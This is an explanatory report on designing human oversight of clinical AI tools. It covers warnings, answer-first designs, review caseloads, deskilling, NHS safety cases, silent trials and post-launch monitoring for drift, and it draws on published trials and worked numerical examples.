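A rule that blocks an order until someone enters a kidney result works no matter how tired the doctor is. Rules can't stop most AI errors, but a hospital can still decide what reviewers see, when they see it and how many cases they get. Researchers have tested several such arrangements, though most of their trials measured the overall quality of the final answers rather than the share of AI errors that reviewers caught.

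### Warnings beside the advice

The simplest change is to put a warning next to the AI's recommendation. The team that ran the earlier trial of planted errors tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (posted June 2026). They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 that the physician could read or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained a serious planted error.

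Physicians in the treatment group also saw two warnings. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. The second was a traffic light for the recommendation they were reviewing. Under the trial's registered plan, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant all three models were completely confident.

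The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). In the first trial, flawed advice had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, so warnings might recover about half that loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The score covers all six cases, so some of the gain may have come from better use of the sound recommendations. The trial also can't show how much of the effect came from the traffic light and how much from the accuracy figure.

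The traffic light is AI output too, and it can be wrong. A false red wastes the doctor's time or leads her to drop good advice. A wrong recommendation without a red light is more dangerous, because she now has a reason to stop looking. Suppose a doctor catches 40% of wrong recommendations when there is no light, 70% of those marked red and 20% of those not marked red. If s is the share of wrong recommendations that the light marks red, then:

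share of errors caught = 0.7 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s)

If the light marks 80% of wrong recommendations red, she catches 60% of the errors. If it marks only 30%, she catches 35%, fewer than she would without the light. On these invented figures, the light must mark at least 40% of wrong recommendations red to be worth having.

The light may also work better in a trial than in a clinic. The researchers planted the errors in the recommendations, so the rating models were not judging their own mistakes. When ChatGPT itself gets a diagnosis wrong, GPT-5.1 has to rate its own mistake, and the other two models may be prone to the same error.

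### Committing to an answer first

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people reason for themselves before they can accept a suggestion. Medicine had versions of it before AI, such as checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that the doctor must name an alternative diagnosis, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). With AI, the usual version hides the system's answer until the doctor has entered her own. The doctor who saw the man with pain in his side would have had to write down her own list of possible causes before she read "kidney stone". She could then have compared the AI's answer with her list, which is the best defence against omissions.

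The evidence for cognitive forcing is fairly good in simple tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which cognitive forcing reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. But three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatry, most clearly among those who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

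These designs take time and irritate users, and those that reduced over-reliance most were often the most frustrating to use. When a design asks doctors to enter their own diagnosis, a frustrated doctor can defeat it by typing the first one that comes to mind.

She must also decide what to do when the AI disagrees with her. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested ways to influence that decision. They gave 96 physicians ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam. Everyone entered a diagnosis before seeing one from GPT-5.2, and could then revise it. The four groups of 24 differed only in what they read about responsibility for errors:

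| What the physicians read | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| A reminder of responsibility whenever the physician and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

The reminder raised diagnostic accuracy by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 4.3 to 20.7), or slightly more than one extra correct diagnosis in ten cases. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no difference, so hospitals may not be able to rely on a line in the user agreement to keep their doctors careful.

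These were small groups in an online simulation, and Liu and Wu warn that alert fatigue could weaken the reminders over time. The software also went straight to the next case when the physician and the AI agreed, so nothing prompted the physician to look again if both were wrong.

### Whether the AI or the doctor goes first

If anchoring were the main danger, doctors should do better when the AI gives its opinion second. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group read the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and then kept or revised them. In both groups, the system could also produce a table comparing the two opinions and criticising each diagnosis. Graders scored the answers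 without knowing where they came from.

| Way of working | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Everett and colleagues also report 90% for the AI alone, close to its median score. The three-point difference between physicians who saw the AI's opinion first and those who saw it second could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw it first scored about nine points higher (95% confidence interval, 1 to 16).

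This does not show that anchoring is harmless, because the AI was usually right, so physicians who moved towards its answer usually improved. Nobody planted errors in its advice, so the trial can't show which order is better for catching them. Among physicians who answered before consulting the AI, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted it and fell in 12. Their first answers also provided the scores without AI, so part of their seven-point gain may reflect a second look at the case.

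The trial also revealed a problem with asking for the AI's opinion second. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had gone first, even though the system had instructions to disregard the physician's answer. A doctor whose own diagnoses come back as a second opinion will feel reassured without good reason.

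The software can keep the two opinions independent by running the AI on the case before it receives the doctor's answer and hiding the result until she has committed to that answer. In this trial, having the doctor go first added only about a minute to cases that took ten or eleven minutes.

### AI that checks the clinician

The roles can also be reversed, with the clinician deciding and the AI checking for mistakes. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, does this with a tool called AI Consult. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the record as the officer fills it in, and shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. The officer must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing but can then ignore it. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh in an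 infant's chest. She credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large study of AI Consult, the Nairobi study of 39,849 visits mentioned earlier. Half of the officers in each clinic had access to the tool. Physicians who did not know which officers had it reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits.

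OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The reviewers saw only the records, so fuller notes could have made the care look better than it was. When two of them reviewed the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

The tool did little until managers pushed officers to use it. In the first month, officers with the tool made only 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, which could be chance, and left about as many problems unresolved. Penda then coached the officers and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, but stayed at 40% among officers who could not see the alerts. Officers also found it awkward to reverse a plan they had already explained to the patient, so Penda had to rewrite the software to deliver alerts within about three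 seconds.

The reviewers still found a treatment error in 34% of the visits in which AI Consult's last check of the treatment showed a green tick. An officer who treats the tick as approval could make the omission errors described in the first section.

A later randomised trial tested whether patients did better when their clinical officer had AI Consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed patients of 103 officers for 14 days. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

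The trial neither showed a benefit to patients nor ruled out a modest one. Expert reviewers again judged the diagnoses and treatment plans in the records to be better with AI Consult. Few patients in primary care become seriously ill within two weeks, whatever their clinician does. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

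The officers often rejected good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Unlike the first study, this trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may help explain the low uptake and the uncertain result.

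AI Consult cost about four US cents per patient in model fees, and officers who used it prescribed about 15 cents less in antibiotics. The coaching and software work would cost far more.

### Planted errors and limits on caseload

Reviewers who are careful in the first month may not be careful a year later. Hospitals can check by planting known errors in reviewers' ordinary work. Airports test security staff this way, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of bags. Hospital software could change a dose in an AI draft, record whether the reviewer corrects it, and restore the right dose before the draft goes any further.

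Planted errors can also give an estimate of how many real errors get through. Suppose a hospital plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 30, or 60%. In the same month they catch 24 real errors. If real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones, then:

real errors in total = 24 / 0.6 = 40

About 16 real errors therefore reached patients. This estimate is rough because only 50 errors were planted. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, which would mean that between about 9 and 28 real errors were missed.

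The larger risk is planting the wrong kind of error. In the paediatric discharge trial, clinicians caught most of the unsupported additions but few of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. A hospital that planted only additions would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. It should plant several kinds of error, including omissions, and report the results for each separately. Planting also makes errors more common than usual, and people tend to find more of what they see often, so reviewers may catch a larger share of errors during the test than they normally do. If the software fails to restore the right dose, the test could also harm a patient.

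The main argument for limiting caseload is arithmetic. If a proper check takes four minutes, a doctor with two hours for review can do 30. If she has 120 drafts to review, she has one minute for each. A limit of 30 means the hospital must pay for more reviewers or produce fewer drafts, and either could cancel the saving that justified using the AI. The experiments on time pressure described earlier gave conflicting results, so they can't be used to set the limit. A hospital could find its own limit by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch on busy and quiet days.

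### Sending the hard cases to people

Another way to reduce the queue is to have people review only the cases the AI is likely to get wrong. The AI could identify these itself by declining to answer when it is uncertain. *AI Consilium* cites work by Vazhentsev and colleagues in which abstention made diagnoses from medical text more reliable. But abstention can't help with confident mistakes, such as the misjudged cancer in the first section.

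A hospital could instead choose cases for review by how complicated the patient's condition is. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the doctors' actual choices. That advantage disappeared, and may have reversed, in patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. Software can count those results without relying on the model's own confidence.

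Sivaraman and colleagues gave six hard cases to 228 US critical care physicians. In 47.1% of decisions made without AI, the physicians chose a treatment that an expert panel considered optimal. If they had always followed the AI's single recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, although their improvement over unaided physicians could be due to chance.

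The physicians adopted the AI's exact plan about as readily when it was poor as when it was good. But when it was poor, many chose a plan one step away from it, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and these nearby plans were often much better. A few wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient. Two less directive formats, a list of options to consider and a list to avoid, gave no clear improvement over working without AI.

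Doctors can therefore contribute in hard cases, but even specialists chose an optimal treatment only about half of the time. A doctor who receives only hard cases also has a more tiring day than the number of cases would indicate, and she gets much less practice because she no longer sees routine ones.

### Loss of skill

Oversight depends on reviewers who could do the work themselves, and reliance on AI may erode that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021.

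In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients during the three months before an AI system was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients during the three months after. The fall is worrying because the doctors were experienced. They may have become used to waiting for the system's marks.

However, the study was observational, and the fall has other possible explanations. Patients were not randomly assigned to examination with or without AI, so those examined without it in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres also became much busier. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and doctors find fewer adenomas when they are hurried. The study had no comparison centres without AI to show whether detection would have fallen anyway.

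In the Penda study, by contrast, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Those who saw the alerts seem to have learned from the corrections. But the tool was still running, so the study can't show whether the improvement would have lasted without it.

The order of work may explain the difference. The colonoscopy system points to a spot while the doctor is still searching, whereas AI Consult comments on what the officer has already written. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Agweyu and colleagues call for research on which designs build skills and which erode them. Trainees could be at greater risk because they may never acquire the skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes this concern, but some of the warnings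 it cites come from opinion pieces and surveys.

The usual proposal is regular practice without AI. A colonoscopy centre might switch the system off for one session in ten, which would also let it track unaided performance. The patients in those sessions would lose whatever benefit the AI brings. The centre would need about 800 unaided examinations in each period to have a good chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, so it could track a department's performance but not an individual doctor's. Practice on stored cases with known answers avoids the risk to patients. Doctors who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's also get a little unaided practice with every case.

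### When review makes the answer worse

If an AI working alone gets better results than a doctor who uses it, the doctor's changes must do more harm than good. Some people conclude that patients would be better off without the doctor's review.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's lead over the physicians who used it was small and could be due to chance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, found a much larger gap. They asked 250 physicians to write treatment plans and scored the plans against requirements set by a panel of senior specialists. Physicians averaged 53 out of 100 alone and 66 with the AI, while the AI's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of physicians who used it. Several of the researchers work for the company that developed the system. The score counts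 only the requirements covered in the written plan, so it may miss steps that a physician would take in practice but didn't write down.

The argument can be put as a formula. Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right, c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and d the share of its right answers that she spoils. Then:

final accuracy = a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × c

Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more of the AI's wrong answers than she replaces right ones with wrong ones. In the CORA experiment, the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 cases where the AI was wrong and with a wrong answer in 67 where it was right, so they had 36 fewer right answers than the AI alone. The condition becomes harder to meet as AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. If a model is right 98% of the time and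 the reviewer corrects a third of its errors, she must spoil fewer than 0.7% of its right answers to improve accuracy.

The arithmetic is sound, but it counts all mistakes as equally harmful. The CORA physicians made about 2.2 correct answers wrong for each wrong answer they corrected. With real patients, review would still have been worthwhile if each error they corrected was more than 2.2 times as harmful as each error they introduced. That is possible if doctors mostly step in when the AI's advice looks dangerous, but nobody measured it.

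The tests also favour the AI because somebody has already collected the facts. The cases in Everett and colleagues' trial came with a history, examination findings and laboratory results. In a clinic, somebody has to notice that the patient looks grey, or that the atrial fibrillation in the record came from a misread ECG.

An average can also hide the patients who most need a doctor. The sepsis system did better than doctors when averaged across all patients, but following it every time in the hard cases would have led to far fewer optimal treatments. A hospital that looked only at the overall result might have let the system decide alone.

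On present evidence, it would be a mistake to remove all review or to assume that review always helps. For each type of case, a hospital can count how often reviewers correct a wrong AI answer and how often they change a right one to a wrong one. It can then stop routine review for the types where these changes cause more harm than they prevent. For other types, it could ask for a second look whenever the doctor and the AI disagree, before either answer reaches the patient.

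## Testing and the safety case before use

Someone has to decide whether to switch a system on before the hospital can count how often review helps. One way to decide is with a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. England has applied this idea to health software since 2009 through two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the hospitals, clinics and other organisations that use their products.

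The current versions (4.2 of DCB0129 and 3.2 of DCB0160) date from 2018, before clinicians had LLMs. Health bodies must have regard to them, but NHS England accepts in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that they do not adequately address AI. Its consultation on revising them closed in September 2026. The basic procedure still suits AI well if somebody measures what goes into it.

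### The procedure

Testing and the safety case start with a specific statement of the intended use. For example, "recommends a dose of enoxaparin for adults with a clot, to a doctor who must approve it" specifies the drug, the patients and the user, while "helps with prescribing" is too vague to test.

A team then lists the hazards, or ways the system could contribute to harm, and estimates how severe and how likely each harm could be. It chooses controls to make the harm less likely or less severe, and estimates the risk that remains. Finally, a named person with the authority to refuse the system decides whether to accept that risk.

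The team records all this in a hazard log, usually a table with a row for each hazard. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires a manufacturer's log to track each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring. A clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety, oversees the work. The safety case report summarises the argument and the evidence.

A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but each hospital has to write its own, because its patients, staff and other software differ. According to the NHS's guide *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the manufacturer's documents also list "transferred" controls, which the hospital has to put in place itself. For example, a manufacturer may assume that a pharmacist will check every dose, but a hospital with no pharmacist on duty at night won't have that control during those hours.

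Teams usually rate severity and likelihood with words from a fixed scale. On the scale that Asgari and colleagues used for AI-drafted notes, the death of one patient is "major" and the deaths of several are "catastrophic". AI hazards may belong in the "catastrophic" category more often than it first seems, because one fault can affect every patient whose doctor uses the model.

Verbal ratings of likelihood are easier to misread than an expected number of errors per year. Asgari and colleagues rated an error's likelihood as "very low" if it occurred in less than 1% of notes. A hospital that produces 10,000 notes a year could have the error in almost 100 of them and still rate its likelihood as "very low".

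### One hazard in full

The earlier enoxaparin error could be entered in a hospital's log as follows, with invented figures. A patient's kidneys fail over a weekend. The laboratory has the new result, but the AI is using Friday's copy of the record, so it recommends the full dose, which is too much for this patient. The drug builds up in the blood and can cause serious bleeding. The severity is major because one patient could die.

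To estimate the likelihood, the team goes through last year's records. It finds 2,000 patients who needed a treatment dose, 100 of whom had severely reduced kidney function. For 20 of those, the AI would have worked from an out-of-date result. The team then considers four possible controls:

| Control | Evidence | Wrong doses a year still getting through |
|---|---|---|
| None | Last year's records | 20 |
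| Software gives no recommendation without a kidney result from the past 24 hours | It blocked 180 of 200 test records with old results (90%) | 2 |
| Pharmacist looks up the result in the laboratory system | Pharmacists caught 28 of 40 planted errors (70%) | 0.6 |
| Staff repeat the blood tests after two days | An audit found that 90% of patients had the tests on time | 0.6, but staff would stop most of them sooner |

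The remaining risk is about three wrong doses in five years. This estimate is uncertain even if the invented test results are typical, because with only 40 planted errors, the pharmacists' true detection rate could be from about 55% to 82%.

The calculation also assumes that the pharmacist catches errors the software misses as often as any others. Suppose the software missed the errors in the 20 test records because a fault had stamped old results with a new date. A pharmacist who trusts the date in the AI's window, instead of opening the laboratory system, will miss the same errors. Two wrong doses a year would then reach patients instead of 0.6. The team should fix the date fault and repeat the test before it asks anyone to accept the risk.

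The medical director can then compare the remaining risk with the number of wrong doses that doctors prescribe without the AI. If that number is five a year, rejecting the system could be more dangerous than using it.

### When "the clinician will check" is the control

A team in a hurry might skip the software block and write "the clinician will check" in the log. If the team assumes that doctors catch 95% of the errors, it will expect them to miss only one of the 20 wrong recommendations each year, and the block will seem unnecessary.

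In the studies of drafted text described earlier, reviewers caught about 16% to 82% of errors, depending on the error and the reviewer. At those rates, between 4 and 17 of the 20 wrong doses would get through. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of an LLM in live use at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, where it gave actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, most often about medication. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully or partly in 59% of those cases. At that rate, about 12 of the 20 wrong doses would get through.

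Follow-up in Kenya confirmed that adopting the bad advice harmed no patients. The study's headline result was that the guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases. A hospital that saw only that figure would have a poor idea of how many errors its clinicians needed to catch.

An unmeasured check can also end up in both safety cases when the manufacturer transfers it to the hospital and the hospital's team copies it into its own log as something doctors already do. NHS England's template has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". Safehand, which trains people to use the standards, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* that people interpret these terms in many ways. If a team counts the doctor's check as an existing control, it may score the initial risk as low and see no reason to add another control.

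A hazard log may list the same doctor as the control for 40 hazards. She can't check every recommendation for 40 kinds of error, even if each entry looks reasonable by itself. Until somebody measures which errors she catches, the safest entry is "not yet measured", with no reduction in the estimated risk.

### What each stage of testing can establish

| Stage | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
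|---|---|---|
| Test on past records | Whether the model's answers are right on cases somebody has already collected | Whether live data arrive in time, and what clinicians do with the answers |
| Silent trial | Whether the system works on live data, and how many alerts it would raise | Whether clinicians would follow good advice and catch errors |
| Small supervised use | How clinicians use the system, and which problems are common | Rare harms, and whether patients do better |
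| Randomised trial | Whether care or outcomes differ with and without the system | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large, and the effect of later versions |

Tests on past records are cheap and can cover many kinds of patient, but they can miss the enoxaparin hazard completely. By the time researchers extract the record, it includes Saturday's kidney result, so the test gives the AI information it would not have had on the day.

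Results from fixed cases also need careful reading. Wang and colleagues tested treatment plans for lung cancer and reported a "complete-and-safe" rate, but they explain that "safe" means only that a plan satisfied their scoring rules. A clinical safety officer who copied that word into a safety case would be claiming something nobody had measured. Normand and colleagues' model flagged all 206 patients who had a medication problem, but with a sample of that size, its true miss rate could still be nearly 2%.

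A silent trial runs the system on live cases without showing its output to the clinicians giving care. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a silent trial tests whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical. It could therefore reveal the weekend gap in kidney results. The team can add stress tests, such as records with a missing weight or a result in the wrong units.

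*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial at seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester. The software looks for 124 kinds of abnormality on a chest X-ray and can move suspicious X-rays up the queue for a radiologist. The trusts first had to choose which abnormalities should count as suspicious. They ran the software, without showing clinicians the results, on 13,802 X-rays requested by GPs in June and July 2024 and on past X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer.

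| Abnormalities that give priority | Cancers given priority | GP X-rays given priority |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

Clinicians chose the list of 32. The researchers estimated that the longest list would have prioritised about two more cancers among the GP patients, but also about 2,250 more X-rays. A queue with more than a third of its X-rays marked urgent is of little help. The results were also used to prepare a DCB0160 safety case.

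The trial has important gaps. Nobody followed up the GP patients, so Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% had a cancer visible on the X-ray. In the confirmed cancer cases, a human reader had already reported an abnormality, so the trial can't show whether the software finds cancers that people miss. The reported 99.95% chance that an X-ray without priority shows no cancer is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers assumed that 99% of all the X-rays showed none. Some of the researchers work for companies that supplied the software.

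Silent trials are easier when the right answer soon becomes known. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, researchers stored a model's predictions of how long children with heart conditions would stay in hospital, and did not show the predictions to clinicians. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* compares these predictions with the actual lengths of stay in 1,052 admissions over six months.

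*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found wide differences in how silent trials are run and no formal guidance for them. An international group, Project CANAIRI, is drafting guidance. Its lead, Associate Professor McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

A silent trial can't measure how often a doctor catches the system's errors, because the doctor never sees the system's output. To measure that, the hospital needs simulations with planted errors, or a period in which a few clinicians use the system and a second person checks every case. A supervised period like this is good at finding common problems, such as alerts that arrive after the patient has left, but poor at ruling out rare ones. If 300 patients pass without a serious error, the true rate could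 still be as high as about 1%.

Showing whether an AI system improves care requires a comparison with similar patients treated without it, and randomisation is the best way to make the groups similar. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that 70 of 86 trials (81%) reported positive results on their main measure. Most of the systems analysed medical images, so the figure is a poor guide to LLMs that recommend drugs. A trial's main measure may also be the number of abnormalities found rather than patients' health. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should work backwards from patient outcomes.

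Even a large trial would probably not detect the enoxaparin hazard. The Nairobi trial could not show whether AI Consult prevented treatment failures, which are far more common than an error that gets through less than once a year in a hospital. The safety case for this hazard therefore has to rest on tests of each control.

### What to fix before launch

The hospital should set its limits before launch, because staff who have spent a year on a project will be tempted to explain away its first bad results. For the dosing tool, it might require pharmacists to catch at least 70% of planted errors. It might also limit how often the software withholds a recommendation, since doctors will look for ways around a block that stops half their orders.

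A stopping rule defines which results will make the hospital pause the system. Suppose the hospital will tolerate one wrong full dose per 1,000 recommendations and decides to pause if it finds three in the first 1,000. It then has about an 8% chance of pausing needlessly if the true rate is exactly at the limit, and about an 88% chance of pausing if the true rate is five times the limit. These figures assume that staff find every wrong dose. A single death that the system may have caused should be enough for a pause, regardless of the number of wrong doses found.

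Someone in the hospital must be able to switch the system off at any hour without waiting for the manufacturer. Doctors then need another way to work out the dose, and staff need to review recommendations already waiting for approval and list the patients a fault may have affected. Oskrochi (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, gives the example of QRISK2, a calculator that GPs use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke. After a coding error was discovered, clinicians had to review seven years' worth of patients again. A hospital can shorten that work if it stores every recommendation with the version of the model that produced it.

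Updates need retesting even when they look like improvements. Asgari and colleagues tried adding a fact-extraction step to their note-writing system to organise the details more precisely, but it made the notes much worse, and they dropped it. They could see the problem because they kept a fixed set of test cases and tried to change one thing at a time. Their 25 cases were enough to reveal a change that large, but would not reliably reveal a rise from one error to two.

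An LLM's supplier may also change the model without the hospital doing anything. The contract should fix the version or require notice of changes, so that the hospital can repeat its tests before using a new version. The hospital should retest the controls too, because an update that changes a date format could disable the block on old kidney results.

### How often hospitals do this work

In early 2025, Oskrochi sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England. Those that replied with figures reported 14,747 digital tools in use, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Where organisations reported on safety documents, 17.3% of the tools had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had no documented assurance. The survey covered all kinds of digital tools, not just AI. Without the documents, an organisation can't show which hazards anyone considered,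 though their absence doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous.

One reason is a lack of staff. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) reports that NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers on average. The average trust in Oskrochi's survey used 107 tools, so a full-time officer would have less than three working days a year for each. The actual time per tool is probably lower, because most officers do this work on top of another job.

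## Monitoring whether the system is still right

A safety officer with so little time for each tool may not check it again after launch, yet a system can get worse even if no one changes it. At the University of Pennsylvania, an algorithm predicts which cancer patients are likely to die, so that doctors remember to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with them. Scientific American reports that a routine check found the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic.

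This is an example of drift, a change over time in patients, data, practice or the model that alters how well the system performs. To detect drift, a hospital has to keep comparing the system's output with the truth, which is often harder to establish after launch than before.

### Why the right answer is often missing

Some predictions can only be checked after a delay, which for 30-day survival is a month. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also tracking how well the model predicts survival to five days, as an early warning. This shortens the wait, but a model could get worse at predicting later deaths while still predicting early ones well.

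The hospital never learns whether some diagnoses were right. A doctor who accepts the system's diagnosis of a kidney stone may not order the scan that would disprove it, and if the patient collapses, the patient may go to a different hospital. The first hospital therefore learns whether the diagnosis was right mainly in cases that somebody doubted.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Staff follow up the high-risk patients, and some who would have returned stay well. Each of them then looks like a false alarm. The table shows the effect for 1,000 invented patients, assuming that follow-up prevents half of the readmissions among those the model flags:

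| | If nobody acts on the flags | If staff follow up flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients readmitted | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients readmitted | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Share of flags that look right | 40% | 20% |
| Share of readmissions the model flagged | 67% | 50% |

The model performs equally well in both columns. A hospital that judged it by the second column might switch it off even though it was preventing 20 readmissions. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this problem in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% below its true value, and the measured share of events detected was about 40% below its true value.

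The share of unflagged patients who stay out of hospital remains a reliable measure as long as the model affects care only through its flags. In both columns, that share is 880 of 900.

A hospital could recover the other measures by hiding the model's output for a random group of patients, but those patients may get worse care once clinicians depend on the model. Ansari and colleagues instead propose estimating how many events the treatment prevented and adding them back. In the example, adding back 20 readmissions among the 100 flagged patients restores the share of correct flags to 40%. This requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, but the hospital can't prove that it has allowed for every difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also handles only one yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it would not suit a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

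Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, used simulations to examine how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated. When clinicians treat nearly everyone the model flags, few untreated high-risk patients remain to show whether its predictions were right.

The bias can also make a harmful system look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the centre starts to treat only the patients a model predicts will live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited now go untreated and die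 sooner, as the model predicted.

The model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) then rises. This common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. In the simplified setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, if nobody received a treatment before and the model directs it to high-risk patients, a fall in AUROC means that the treatment is helping them.

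### What to log

A hospital can't investigate an error unless it stored what happened at the time. For the enoxaparin tool in the previous section, the log should answer these questions:

| What to store | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with their times | Did the AI use Friday's kidney result or Saturday's? |
| Model version | Did the errors begin with an update? |
| Raw output | What did the model produce before other software shortened or suppressed it? |
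| What the clinician saw | Did the warning reach the screen before she signed the order? |
| Final decision | Did she follow the recommendation, change it or reject it? |
| Outcome | Did the patient bleed, or did the clot grow? |

Suppose the model recommended the right dose "once a day", but the display window was too narrow and cut off those words, so the doctor prescribed the wrong frequency. If the hospital had stored only the model's raw output, it would blame the doctor. It would blame the model if it had stored only what appeared on the screen.

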